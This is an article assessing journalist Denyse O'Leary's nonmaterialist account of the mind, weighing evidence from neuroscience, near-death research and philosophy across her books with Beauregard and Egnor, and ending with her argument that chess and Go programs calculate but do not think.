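# Denyse O'Leary's nonmaterialist view of mind and her case against thinking machines

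## O'Leary and the case against materialism in The Spiritual Brain

Denyse O'Leary is a Toronto-based journalist who writes about science, religion and artificial intelligence. She holds that the brain does not produce the human mind, and that computers therefore cannot think, be conscious or hold a person's mind. According to HarperCollins' page for *The Spiritual Brain*, her work has appeared in *The Toronto Star* and *The Globe & Mail*. Much of her work concerns intelligent design, the proposal that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things and of the universe. O'Leary (2008) called the controversy over it the most interesting beat she had covered. By then she had written a book on the subject, *By Design or by Chance?* (2004), and was blogging for Uncommon Descent, a site for supporters of the idea. *Denyse O'Leary on the Meyer controversy* (2004), a critical post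 on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, describes her as a "post-darwinist", someone who accepts evolution but doubts that Darwinism explains it adequately. She later wrote regularly for Mind Matters News, a site about human and artificial intelligence. Its publisher is the Walter Bradley Center, part of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle think tank at the centre of the intelligent design movement.

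O'Leary made the philosophical part of her case in two books, *The Spiritual Brain* (2007), written with Mario Beauregard, a neuroscientist at the Université de Montréal, and *The Immortal Mind* (2025), written with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor. She and Beauregard present the argument of the 2007 book jointly, but Beauregard is its "I", and the brain-imaging experiments come from his laboratory.

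### Materialism and its promissory note

Materialism is the view that only physical things exist, so the mind is just the working of the brain. In *The Spiritual Brain* (2007), Beauregard and O'Leary call their position nonmaterialist. They hold that the mind is real, is distinct from the brain, and can act on it. Dualism is the broader category, which includes any view that mental things or properties are not physical. The best-known version is Descartes's, which treats mind and matter as two separate substances.

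Materialists are usually open to machine minds, because if thinking and feeling are things that a physical organ does, it is hard to see why only that organ could do them. Some materialists disagree because they think the chemistry of living tissue matters as well as its organisation. Dualism alone doesn't rule out machine minds, since a dualist could hold that whatever law ties experience to brains would also tie it to suitable machines. To rule them out, O'Leary needs to show that the human mind is something no arrangement of parts can produce. *The Spiritual Brain* (2007) is her first attempt, with Beauregard, to show this, though its opening chapter also touches on chess computers and why calculating isn't planning.

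The two authors start with the weakness of the materialist position. They quote the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2007 that neither of the main scientific problems about consciousness had a solution, yet identified consciousness with the activity of the brain. They attribute his confidence to what the philosopher Karl Popper called promissory materialism, the trust that future science will explain the mind in physical terms, whatever the present evidence. The philosopher Menuge (2009), of Concordia University, Wisconsin, adds in a friendly review, *Materialism, We Presume*, that a person can keep up this attitude indefinitely and so never has to take a rival proposal seriously.

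This objection has some merit, because an explanation that somebody expects to have one day is not evidence now. But trusting that an explanation will come can be reasonable, depending on the approach's record so far. Materialists can point to drugs, strokes and anaesthetics, which alter the mind by altering the brain. Beauregard and O'Leary also rely on explanations they don't yet have. They grant that no current nonmaterialist view answers all the questions, and they never specify how a mind would move an ion. They also concede that the failure of current materialist explanations does not demonstrate that a nonmaterialist one is true, so they need positive evidence.

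They have one further argument that would work without it. Pinker has written that evolution shaped our brains "for fitness, not for truth". If so, they ask, why should a materialist trust the reasoning that led to materialism? Menuge, who traces this argument to C. S. Lewis, thinks the book could have made more of it. The usual answer is that an animal with badly wrong beliefs about cliffs and predators tends to die, so selection for fitness often favors accurate beliefs. That answer works less well for beliefs about metaphysics. This weakness would give materialists reason to be less confident in their view, but not enough reason to believe in a nonphysical mind.

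The strength of Beauregard and O'Leary's case depends largely on which materialists their evidence is supposed to refute. They describe three kinds. Eliminative materialists expect science to drop the notion of mind altogether. Epiphenomenalists grant that the mind exists but deny that it does anything, much as a steam whistle does nothing to drive the locomotive. Identity theorists say that the mind exists and has effects, because mental events are brain events. But when Beauregard and O'Leary turn to the evidence, they argue against the view that the mind "does not exist or else it has no influence", which identity theorists reject.

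Beauregard and O'Leary object that nobody can test identity theory. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, and they cite an estimate by the writer Eric Harth that a record of which ones were active during a single second would fill about 110 million books. They are right that such a record would be impractical, but this has little bearing on whether the theory is true, and Beauregard's own brain-scan research doesn't use one.

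### A brain that connects but does not create

In the introduction, Beauregard compares the brain to a swimming pool. Olympic swimming needs an Olympic-class pool, which makes the events feasible at a given place but does not create them. Similarly, he argues, a human brain connects a mind to the world without producing it, and a mole's brain could not make that connection. The last chapter adds a comparison that goes back to William James. A television set turns waves that exist apart from it into picture and sound, and the brain may likewise transmit thoughts that it does not generate.

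Beauregard calls his account of how mind and brain interact the psychoneural translation hypothesis. He proposes that a mental process, such as a fear or an intention, translates automatically into nerve signals and then into changes in hormones or the immune system. Every mental process has a counterpart in the brain but is not identical to it. He also calls mind and brain complementary aspects of a single "transcendental reality", so he is not a Cartesian dualist.

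Stauffer (2008), then a philosophy of religion student at Denver Seminary and well disposed to the book, found Beauregard's account of how mental states relate to brain states unclear. In his review *The Spiritual Brain*, he asked whether each mental state has its own brain state, which Beauregard doesn't specify. If each does, somebody could in principle compile a dictionary translating one into the other, which Beauregard says nobody can do. If several mental states share a brain state, no dictionary is possible, but then something has to explain what makes those mental states different.

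The receiver comparison helps answer materialists, who often point out that damage to the brain damages the mind. Menuge replies, following the book, that a broken telephone also stops emitting a voice, and nobody concludes that the telephone was the speaker. Loss of function alone therefore can't decide between the two pictures. Changes of character are harder for the comparison to explain. Beauregard and O'Leary themselves report that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, can become impulsive, stop caring about consequences and fail to observe moral rules. A faulty television blurs the picture or loses the sound, but it doesn't usually change the personality of a character in the film. One can say that the mind is as moral as before and the damaged brain garbles its instructions, but that would explain any symptom equally well, and it removes most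 of the comparison's content. A mind at work while the brain was not would be much stronger evidence, which is why near-death experiences matter so much in both of O'Leary's books.

### Whether quantum physics makes room for choice

If the mind acts on the brain, it must change what the matter in the brain does, and *The Spiritual Brain* uses quantum physics to argue that it can. According to the book, materialism requires every event to have a classical physical cause, which fixes its effect as surely as one billiard ball moves another. But signals cross the gaps between neurons with the help of ions, and ions obey quantum physics, in which the present state fixes only the probabilities of what comes next. The book argues that nothing therefore drives the brain to one particular decision. In this account, the brain contains a "smear" of possibilities, and the mind settles which of them becomes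 real by paying attention.

To explain the settling, they rely on a model by the physicist Henry Stapp and the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz, which uses the quantum Zeno effect. Over a very short time *t*, the chance that an undisturbed quantum system leaves its starting state grows roughly as (*t*/*τ*)², where *τ* is a constant of the system. Measuring the system *N* times during that interval divides it into *N* equal steps. Each step contributes only (*t*/*Nτ*)², for a total of about (*t*/*τ*)²/*N*, so with enough measurements the system hardly ever leaves its starting state. In the Stapp and Schwartz model, attention is this kind of measurement, and a person who keeps attending to an idea holds its pattern of neurons in place.

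However, randomness alone does not amount to choice. The book gives the example of a woman who sometimes buys a newspaper on her way home. Suppose the state of her brain gives a 70 percent probability that she buys one today. If the outcome is random with those odds, she has no more control than she would under determinism. If her mind changes the odds, then quantum mechanics gives the wrong probabilities for brains, and researchers should be able to measure the discrepancy.

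Stapp and Schwartz avoid this problem. In their model, the mind chooses what to attend to and sustains that attention, which it can do without changing the odds of each result. But as Beauregard and O'Leary acknowledge, the model "assumes the existence of a mind that chooses the subject of attention". An argument with that premise can show, at best, that physics does not forbid such a mind.

Other steps in the argument are also weak. Materialists accept quantum physics, and a chance event is still a physical event, so indeterminism isn't a problem for them. Measurement doesn't require anyone's attention, since a laser pulse can do it in the laboratory. The model also depends on John von Neumann's interpretation of quantum theory, which is one of several, and most of the others give consciousness no special role. The Spiritual Brain correctly explains that Newton's laws work well for objects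 made of enormous numbers of particles. It would therefore have to show that uncertainty about an ion persists up to the firing of whole networks of neurons and isn't averaged away. The book says at one point that experiments have shown the Zeno effect at work in attention, but a page later it says that the model "posits" the parallel.

### Controlling emotion and losing a fear

The experiments are more solid, and Beauregard ran several of them himself. He and his doctoral student Johanne Lévesque showed ten men, aged 20 to 42, short excerpts from neutral and erotic films inside a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The men first watched and reacted normally. They then tried to observe their reactions with detachment, and all of them suppressed their arousal. When the men were aroused, the scans showed activity in the right amygdala and the hypothalamus,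 regions involved in emotion and bodily response. Suppression was associated with activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex and the right anterior cingulate cortex, which are involved in control.

Twenty women and fourteen girls aged eight to ten did much the same with films about the death of a loved one. Both groups reported that they could suppress their sadness, but the girls needed more prefrontal activity to do it.

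In a 2003 study, Lévesque and another student, Vincent Paquette, treated twelve women for a phobia of spiders in four weekly three-hour group sessions. The women began with fifty colour photographs, moved on to films, then sat in a room with live spiders. In the last session, all of them touched a tarantula. Before treatment, films of spiders triggered activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, which the team interpreted as an effort to control fear, and in the parahippocampal cortex, which they linked to the memory of fear. After treatment, neither region showed significant activity, and the women's scans looked much more like those of thirteen women who had never feared spiders. Schwartz had earlier found a similar result in obsessive-compulsive disorder. He taught eighteen unmedicated patients to treat their compulsions as false messages from the brain and to turn to another activity.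 Twelve improved markedly over ten weeks, and their scans also changed.

Beauregard and O'Leary sum up these results as "Change the mind and you change the brain." An identity theorist can agree, taking this to mean that one brain system has altered another, as when the prefrontal cortex damps down the amygdala or repeated practice rewires a fear circuit. This reading fits the details rather well, since every act of control in these studies came with activity in the regions that neuroscientists associate with control. Beauregard attributes the girls' extra effort to immature wiring between the prefrontal cortex and the emotional regions, and a materialist would offer the same explanation. An act of will that changed the brain but had no brain activity of its own would be strong evidence for the nonmaterialist view, but none of these experiments found or looked for one.

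Beauregard and O'Leary reply in part that Schwartz's patients got better because the therapy treats the mind as independent of the brain. But a patient can learn to think "it's not me, it's my OCD" without holding any theory about souls, and the thought may help whether or not the theory behind it is right. The studies do count against any materialist who says that deliberate effort makes no difference.

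### Placebos

The same dispute arises over the placebo effect, the improvement that follows when a patient believes in a remedy that has no relevant physical action. Beauregard and O'Leary say it helps perhaps 35 to 45 percent of patients in a trial's control group. They also cite a 2001 study in which people with Parkinson's disease who received a placebo showed activity in the brain's damaged dopamine system. In research at the University of Michigan, young men given painful jaw injections reported relief from a sham painkiller, and several brain regions that deal with pain responded less. Some patients improved after sham surgery. In one trial with thirty Parkinson's patients, quality of life a year later depended on which operation patients thought they had undergone, not on the one they had actually had.

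The size of the placebo effect is open to question. The Danish researchers Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche compared placebo with no treatment across 114 studies and found little evidence of powerful clinical effects. Placebos had no significant benefit on yes-or-no outcomes, and their benefit on graded outcomes was smaller in larger trials. Beauregard and O'Leary answer that brain imaging has shown the effect to be real. It has, but that doesn't support the figure of 35 to 45 percent. Patients given a placebo also get better on their own, and only a comparison with untreated patients can separate that improvement from the placebo effect.

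Even if the effect is large, a materialist can offer an explanation. The book quotes one, that "the brain manipulates itself", which the authors call incoherent. They argue that the effect depends on what the patient believes, and that if the Parkinson's patients' brains had been able to heal themselves, they would have needed no treatment, sham or otherwise. This is their most direct reply to the materialist reading, but it falls short. If a belief is a state of the brain, the doctor's assurance produces that state, which in turn releases the dopamine. The brain can therefore release the dopamine itself and still need the assurance to trigger it. Calling this account incoherent assumes that beliefs are not physical. The book even contains some evidence for the materialist side. Fabrizio Benedetti found that painkillers worked less well in people who had lost the ability to expect relief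 because of Alzheimer's disease, so the expectation, at least, seems to need a working brain.

### The Carmelite nuns

The book got its publicity from a study that Beauregard and Paquette published in *Neuroscience Letters* in 2006. Their subjects were fifteen Carmelite nuns from Quebec, aged 23 to 64, who had together spent about 210,000 hours in prayer. The researchers had hoped to record a mystical experience as it happened, but the prioress told them that God can't be summoned at will, so they asked each nun to close her eyes and relive her most intense mystical experience since joining the order. For comparison, each nun also relived her most intense state of union with another human being and had a period of rest. A second experiment repeated the conditions with electrodes on the scalp.

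During the mystical condition, the scanner showed activity in many brain areas, including the parietal and visual cortex, the caudate nucleus, the insula and the brain stem. The electrodes picked up more theta waves than in the other conditions. These slow waves are also found in deep meditation. Several nuns said their memory had turned into a fresh experience of God's presence.

Beauregard set out to test whether a single "God spot" in the temporal lobes produces such experiences, and the result counts against that. It also suggests, less strongly, that the nuns were doing something other than remembering a strong emotion. The scans don't show more than this. Stauffer saw no reason why activity in several regions should require a nonmaterial cause, and he found little argument for how a scan could tell a real encounter from a hallucination that the person believes. The study's design strengthens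 his second point. Beauregard justified using memories by saying that people who relive an event tend to use the same brain regions as they did the first time. If that is right, the pattern would look much the same whether or not anything outside the nun was acting on her.

In his introduction, Beauregard says the findings are consistent with contact with an outside reality but do not by themselves demonstrate it. In the last chapter he makes a stronger claim, that the evidence supports the view that mystics do contact a real force outside themselves. There he also draws on near-death reports and his own mystical experiences. The publisher, HarperCollins, goes further still, advertising "compelling evidence that religious experiences have a nonmaterial origin".

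Readers were divided over *The Spiritual Brain*. Publishers Weekly called it a "sweeping critique" of attempts to explain religious experience away, and Menuge praised its treatment of rival views. Stauffer accepted its conclusion as the best available hypothesis, but thought Beauregard and O'Leary were much better at criticising materialism than at providing evidence for a spiritual brain, which seems right about the experiments discussed above. In *Uncommon IDiocy at Uncommon Descent* (2008), the neurologist Steven Novella responded to O'Leary's blog posts on nonmaterialist neuroscience rather than to the book, and was scathing about her lack of scientific background and her polemical style. In *A Science-Based Case for the Immortality of the Human Soul* (2025), an article for the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, O'Leary recalled that she and Beauregard had met far less willingness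 to listen than she found by the time of her second book on the subject.

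## The Immortal Mind: abstract thought and free will as powers outside the brain

O'Leary wrote *The Immortal Mind* (2025) with a new co-author, Michael Egnor, and it makes a narrower claim than her earlier work on the subject. Egnor is a professor of neurosurgery at Stony Brook University in New York and has performed about 7,000 brain operations. He wrote for Mind Matters News, where O'Leary edited his work. In a podcast interview, ID the Future's *Denyse O'Leary* (2025), she said that she did most of the day-to-day writing of the book. Egnor went over all of it and supplied the clinical stories.

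The 2007 book treated fears, beliefs and intentions alike as mental processes that act on the brain. Egnor and O'Leary instead divide the mind in two. In her CBHD article, O'Leary lists movement, sensation, memory and emotion as material powers, which belong to the brain and which humans share with animals. She classes abstract thought and moral choice as immaterial powers, which only humans have. The scheme comes from Aristotle by way of Thomas Aquinas. In this tradition a soul is whatever makes a body alive, so a sparrow has one, but only the human soul has powers that no bodily organ produces.

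This makes the position much easier to defend. Egnor can agree that wine changes the emotions and Alzheimer's disease destroys memory by acting only on the brain. He also grants that reasoning ordinarily needs a working brain, though he denies that the brain is sufficient for it. But much of the 2007 evidence no longer helps, since the position now attributes the fear of spiders and the relief of pain to the brain. And if reasoning ordinarily needs the brain, a brain injury that impairs reasoning is evidence neither for nor against Egnor. He needs cases in which brain activity produces everything except reasoning, or in which reasoning continues without the brain activity that should produce it.

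### Stimulating the brain

Wilder Penfield, a Montreal neurosurgeon, operated on epilepsy patients while they were awake and stimulated the surface of the brain with an electrode to find out what each part did. Patients moved, felt tingling, saw lights or relived scenes from the past. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he wrote that stimulation had never made a patient believe or decide anything. In Mind Matters' *Does Neuroscience Show That We Are Mere Biological Machines?* (2025), O'Leary reports that when she asked Egnor for his best evidence, he cited a much larger sample: 250 million seizures over two centuries, some 400,000 awake brain-mapping operations in the United States, and 20,000 Americans with permanent deep brain stimulators. He said none of these had ever evoked reason or free will.

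The totals are less impressive than they look, because hardly anyone was checking those seizures for reasoning. Neurologists, Penfield among them, have also described "forced thinking", in which a seizure begins with a thought that intrudes on the patient. An electrode is also a crude tool that drives thousands of neurons at once, in a pattern the brain never uses. Penfield could make patients cry out or stop talking, but he couldn't make them say a sentence. He evoked memories, which Egnor and O'Leary assign to the brain, in only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he stimulated. If stimulation so rarely evokes even a material power, its failure to evoke a chain of reasoning is weak evidence that reasoning is immaterial.

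Later surgeons got closer to the will than Penfield. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Michel Desmurget and colleagues, 2009) describes seven awake patients whose brains were stimulated. Three were stimulated in the parietal cortex and felt a strong desire to move part of the body, such as a hand or a foot. With more current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still. The other four were stimulated in the premotor cortex and moved without feeling any intention to and without noticing. Egnor could answer that an urge is not a choice, since he defines the will as the appetite that follows on reason. But then it is hard to see what result would count against him. If an electrode did make somebody choose, he could say that the choice was not free, so stimulation could never evoke free will whatever the brain does.

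Egnor also argues for free will on the grounds that morality would be impossible without it. Why Evolution Is True's *ID advocate Michael Egnor defends free will, misleads his audience* replies that praise and punishment can change how people behave even without free will, which is all a moral code needs to work.

Arithmetic is the best test of the other immaterial power, abstract thought, because it is easy to measure. Hugues Duffau and colleagues (2002) mapped the left parietal lobe of a patient with a tumour and found that stimulating some sites disrupted multiplication, while stimulating others disrupted subtraction. Esther Kutter and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients. Some fired more during addition and others during subtraction, whether the instruction came as a word or as a sign. Egnor's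 view can accommodate both results, since he says that the intellect normally needs the brain. But he would not have predicted separate cells for adding and subtracting, whereas the materialist view requires something like them.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch raised a related case in a debate with Egnor in June 2025. According to Mind Matters' account (2025), Koch described a girl of about 14 who suffered sudden attacks of guilt. Her doctors found a tumour in the anterior cingulate cortex. Stimulating the area made her feel guilty, and the attacks stopped after the tumour was removed. Koch asked what a soul would add to that explanation. Egnor replied that guilt is an emotion, and emotions come from the brain. His reply is consistent with his scheme, but it implies that the feeling of having done wrong is material while the judgement that one has done wrong is not, and the two are hard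 to separate in ordinary life.

### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures from spreading. Egnor did this for a patient who told him a few days later that he felt like the same person. His second main argument comes from experiments by Alice Cronin at MIT. She showed a picture of a violin to one hemisphere of split-brain patients, and pictures of an artist's palette, a toilet plunger and a stethoscope to the other. Patients matched the violin with the palette, because both have to do with art. Egnor says that no part of the brain had received both pictures, so something other than the brain must have compared them.

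The classic experiments, which Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, suggest the opposite. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the visual field, and usually only the left one can speak. A patient shown an object on the left says nothing was there, but picks the object out with the left hand. Egnor can accept this too, since he says that surgery splits perception but leaves conception whole. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a result that is harder to reconcile with his view. If the right hemisphere sees the word "hot" and the left sees "dog", the patient says "dog" and draws a fire with the left hand, but never reports a hot dog. Combining the two words is the kind of conceptual linking that should survive the operation if Egnor is right.

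Some evidence does favour unity. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested a patient who could report the location of something shown anywhere in the visual field, using either hand or speech. Researchers from both sides of the resulting dispute later agreed in a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), that the evidence could not settle whether such patients have one consciousness or two. They also discussed physical explanations for whatever unity remains: the operation spares many connections below the cortex, each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and over the years the hemispheres may learn to cue each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face.

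The spared connections matter most for the violin. A midbrain structure called the superior colliculus receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends it to both, so Egnor's claim that the two pictures never meet in the brain goes beyond what anyone has established. Cronin, publishing as Alice Cronin-Golomb, proposed a route through the brain in her 1986 paper on such patients, *Subcortical transfer of cognitive information in subjects with complete forebrain commissurotomy*.

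Bekir and colleagues tested four patients who had undergone surgery on the corpus callosum. Surgeons had cut it completely in three of them, but the fourth, BT, had kept about a centimetre at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a patient's finger, and the patient had to point to the same place on either that hand or the other. One of the fully split patients got 26 out of 26 right on the same hand but 4 out of 30 across hands. BT scored 10 out of 10 both ways and showed no sign of a split on any other test. Using brain scans, Santander and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that a small remnant keeps the hemispheres working together.

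Most of these tests involve touch and sight, so they don't measure abstract thought directly. But they show that the unity of a person's responses depends on a particular centimetre of tissue, and it would be odd for an immaterial intellect to need it. The will doesn't always stay unified either. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, which is critical of materialism, describes patients who find one hand reaching for clothes they don't want to wear. It adds that they experience this as a misbehaving limb and don't sense a second person inside them, which is a fair point in Egnor's favour.

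### Missing brain tissue and joined brains

Mind Matters' *Are Human Beings Machines?* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Egnor told an audience about "Cindy", a girl who was born without most of her brain but was fully conscious. O'Leary makes a similar point about people who live normally with half a brain. She says that a three-legged dog can't win a serious race against four-legged ones, and that if the mind were material, losing part of the brain should always have a similar effect.

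Many material things have spare capacity, though. A person with one kidney can be healthy. O'Leary herself notes that surgeons usually remove a hemisphere that has already stopped working, and that in young children the other one takes over many of its functions. But these patients typically lose half their field of vision and have one weak hand.

Another difficulty is that consciousness in general isn't one of the immaterial powers, since animals feel and see. Cindy's being awake and aware therefore isn't evidence that abstract thought can occur without a brain. Her case would support that claim only if she were reasoning with too little brain to do it. A review in Dignitas, the CBHD's journal, praises the book for its cases of patients who lost brain tissue and kept their personality and memory. But memory is a material power, so by Egnor and O'Leary's own account the tissue these patients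 had left was enough for it.

Egnor and O'Leary cite Canadian conjoined twins who have a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the relays deep in the brain for sensory and motor signals. According to the book, the twins share some feelings and can move each other's limbs, but each had to learn the alphabet and mathematics for herself. Egnor and O'Leary conclude that two intellects can't merge. A materialist would expect the same pattern, because the twins share a relay for sensation and movement but each has her own cortex to learn with, so the case doesn't favour either view.

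### Near-death experiences and returning lucidity

O'Leary thinks the hardest fact for materialists to explain is the veridical near-death experience, in which a revived patient reports details that others later confirm. She gives the example of a woman who had attempted suicide and afterwards told her psychiatrist, Bruce Greyson, about a spaghetti stain on his tie that he had hidden from his colleagues. Greyson told the story in his book *After* (2021), about fifty years after it happened.

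She also rejects some rival explanations of near-death experiences. Egnor reports that the many oxygen-deprived patients he has treated were terrified and confused, with none of the peace of a near-death experience. Carl Sagan suggested that the tunnel and the light are memories of birth, but a sceptical researcher found the same content in the experiences of people born by Caesarean section. O'Leary is right that this rules out Sagan's idea.

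The AWARE II study tried to detect such experiences under controlled conditions. It covered 567 cardiac arrests, which 53 patients survived, according to *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*. The researchers interviewed 28 of the survivors. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* reports that 11 of them (39.3 percent) had memories suggesting consciousness. Six of the 11 had a transcendent near-death experience, and three had something like a dream. During resuscitation, a tablet displayed pictures and headphones played words. None of the 28 identified the picture, and one identified the words.

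The study also challenges the assumption that the brain is inactive throughout resuscitation. In some patients, electrodes detected organised activity as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though the brain was getting far too little oxygen. The researchers didn't link that activity to any survivor's memories, so it doesn't explain the experiences. But O'Leary's argument requires that patients had no detectable brain activity when they saw what they later described, and an account given after waking seldom establishes when that was.

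Even a perfect case would be a problem for *The Immortal Mind*. Patients report seeing a room, hearing voices, feeling at peace and remembering it all later. Sensation, emotion and memory are the material powers in the book's account, and Egnor told Koch that the body is necessary for them. If someone saw a stained tie while their brain was inactive, then sensation isn't a power of the brain, and the book draws the line between the two kinds of power in the wrong place. Such a case would be far better evidence for the 2007 theory, in which the whole mind could separate from the brain.

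The same goes for people with advanced dementia who suddenly become lucid. O'Leary repeats the book's claim that more than 80 percent of the 124 dementia patients in one study became lucid again at least once. But the study, *Spontaneous Remission of Dementia Before Death* by Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson, collected 124 reports of lucid episodes, so every patient in the sample had had one. The 80 percent is the share of episodes in which observers described the recovery as complete, not the share of dementia patients who become lucid. O'Leary also uses the figure to introduce lucidity when death is not in sight, but most of these patients died within hours or days.

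The episodes are remarkable, and they suggest that dementia sometimes blocks memories it hasn't destroyed. But patients mostly regain memory, which Egnor and O'Leary attribute to the brain. O'Leary hopes, as any materialist could, that research will find physical correlates of lucidity that could lead to treatments.

### Whether grasping a concept takes an immaterial power

Egnor and O'Leary also have a philosophical argument, much older than brain surgery, which doesn't depend on any of these patients. It runs roughly as follows:

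1. People can grasp concepts, such as justice or triangularity, that are universal and exact.
2. Nothing material is universal and exact.
3. A power that grasps such things must be like them in this respect.
4. So the power of abstract thought is immaterial.

The third premise looks wrong as it stands, because a representation needn't share the properties of what it represents. The word "enormous" is short, and a formula a few centimetres long can describe an infinite series. So a pattern of neurons might represent all triangles without being universal itself.

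Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, has a reply that doesn't need the third premise. In *Kurzweil’s Phantasms*, a review for First Things, he argues that a picture of a black isosceles triangle could stand for triangles in general, black triangles, or a dunce cap. Adding a label doesn't help, since the label needs interpreting too. Feser says every material system, however complex, is ambiguous in this way, while the concept of a triangle is about triangles and nothing else.

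James Ross made the point more precise in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), using an example from Saul Kripke. Define a function ⊕ so that *x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* when both numbers are below 57, and *x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise. If a machine has only handled numbers below 57, its outputs fit both ⊕ and addition. Raising the limit doesn't help, because any machine wears out after finitely many sums, so some rule of this kind will always match everything it did. Ross concludes that no physical process is definitely addition. He argues that a person who adds is definitely adding, so their thinking is not just a physical process.

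This argument is better than any of the clinical ones. A materialist can reply that a device's history fixes its meaning, so that brain cells stand for addition because learning shaped them to track sums. Feser answers that the causes are open to several interpretations too. Alternatively, a materialist can deny that human thought is as definite as Ross supposes. Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, whose past calculations are also finite and who may have nothing in mind that rules out ⊕. Feser finds this denial barely coherent, since whoever asserts it presumably means something definite by it.

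An immaterial intellect doesn't explain how meaning can be exact, though he may be right that materialists haven't yet explained it either. Both sides have the same problem until someone explains how a thing can mean addition rather than ⊕, and saying that the thing has no physical parts doesn't explain that.

### Whether a soul without parts can end

O'Leary accepts that near-death experiences could show at most that the mind outlasts the brain for a while. For immortality she and Egnor rely on another argument, which they give in *Immortality of the Soul Is a Reasonable Belief*, an excerpt from the book:

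1. To die is to disintegrate, that is, to come apart.
2. Only something with parts can come apart.
3. The rational soul has no parts.
4. So the rational soul cannot die.

Split brains and conjoined twins are meant to support the third premise, but they do so only weakly. Immanuel Kant attacked the first premise in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in reply to a similar proof by Moses Mendelssohn. Kant said that something without parts can't break up, but it can still have a degree of strength, as consciousness does when a person grows drowsy. That degree could gradually fall to zero, and the soul would then cease to exist without breaking up.

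Egnor and O'Leary's own examples raise the same doubt. When a sparrow dies, they write, its matter goes to other creatures and "the form vanishes". The form is the sparrow's soul, so they accept that a soul can stop existing. They compare the human soul to justice and the number 7, which can't die because they never begin or end, but people do begin. If the soul were enough like a number to guarantee that it will never end, the likeness would also guarantee that it never began, which Catholics such as O'Leary and Egnor don't believe. They also say that a moral choice remains after death because it isn't physical. It will always be true that somebody made the choice, but the same is true of any past event, including a sparrow's flight, so this kind of permanence doesn't show that a soul survives.

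### Reception

The book got a friendlier reception than its predecessor. In June 2025, Egnor appeared with Koch on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine. He debated Shermer on Piers Morgan's programme in July and at the COSM technology conference in November. O'Leary takes these courteous exchanges as a sign that materialism is losing ground. In Mind Matters' *Science* (2025), she writes that far more people now see the nonmaterialist approach as reasonable and based on evidence. Shermer's own estimate hardly supports this. On a scale from 1 to 99, he gave Egnor's view a 1 and said that good arguments might raise that to 10.

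In *Skeptic Michael Shermer’s (Non)-Vision of the Soul* (Mind Matters, 2025), O'Leary reports Shermer's main complaint, that "soul" is a placeholder. He argued that a good explanation shows how something works, and that nobody has explained how a soul registers light or moves the throat muscles. He also asked why anyone would need a brain if a soul could reason without one. Egnor replied that reason and free will are abilities and have no location, so it makes no sense to ask where they come from. He added that quantum mechanics is stranger than anything he was proposing. His first reply addresses Shermer's question about where the soul goes at death, but not how a soul works. As for the second, physicists accept quantum mechanics despite its strangeness because it predicts measurements with great accuracy.

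Reviews in religious publications were favourable. The Dignitas reviewer praised the book's clinical detail but thought it wouldn't persuade everyone. Catholic Insight's *The Immortal Mind* (2025) found it intriguing, if "a bit of a pot-pourri", and cautioned readers about what "proof" means in such matters. In October 2025, Mind Matters' *Surprisingly Polite Response to Non-Materialist Book on the Mind* promised news of another book by Egnor and O'Leary, but that book does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

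## Why O'Leary holds that computers calculate but do not think

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its three programmers shared the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for the first program to do so. In the opening chapter of *The Spiritual Brain*, Beauregard and O'Leary complain that commentators missed that the programmers were as human as Kasparov. They argue that the match only compared a person who plays chess by writing a program with a person who plays it unaided.

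### Whose intelligence beat Kasparov

The two authors compare Deep Blue to Hamlet. Hamlet's lines seem intelligent because Shakespeare was, and Deep Blue seems intelligent because "an intelligence created it". One can accept this without believing in souls. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, called his defeat a human achievement by the IBM team and wrote that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. Prospect's *The Next Move* argued that the machine no more deserved words like "brilliance" than a storm cloud or a chainsaw does.

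The argument resembles intelligent design, which Beauregard and O'Leary defend a few pages later, since both trace a thing's apparent purpose to a mind outside it. The inference is safer for Deep Blue than for living things, because everyone knows who designed Deep Blue. But the parallel creates a problem for O'Leary, who believes that God made people. If a made thing's intelligence really belonged to its maker, Kasparov's would belong to God, and he would be no more of a chess player than Deep Blue. She has to say that people received something a machine can't receive, which requires a separate argument.

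The comparison with Hamlet also fits poorly when a machine learns. Shakespeare thought of every line Hamlet speaks, but Deep Blue's programmers could not have found its best moves themselves, though they wrote the rules by which it judged a position. The comparison fits even worse for AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. University of Bristol's *Second Article on New Scientist* points out that none of AlphaGo's programmers could come close to beating it, and that they don't understand its strategies. The article contrasts this with Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". AlphaGo's engineers knew how to order it to learn without knowing how it would end up playing.

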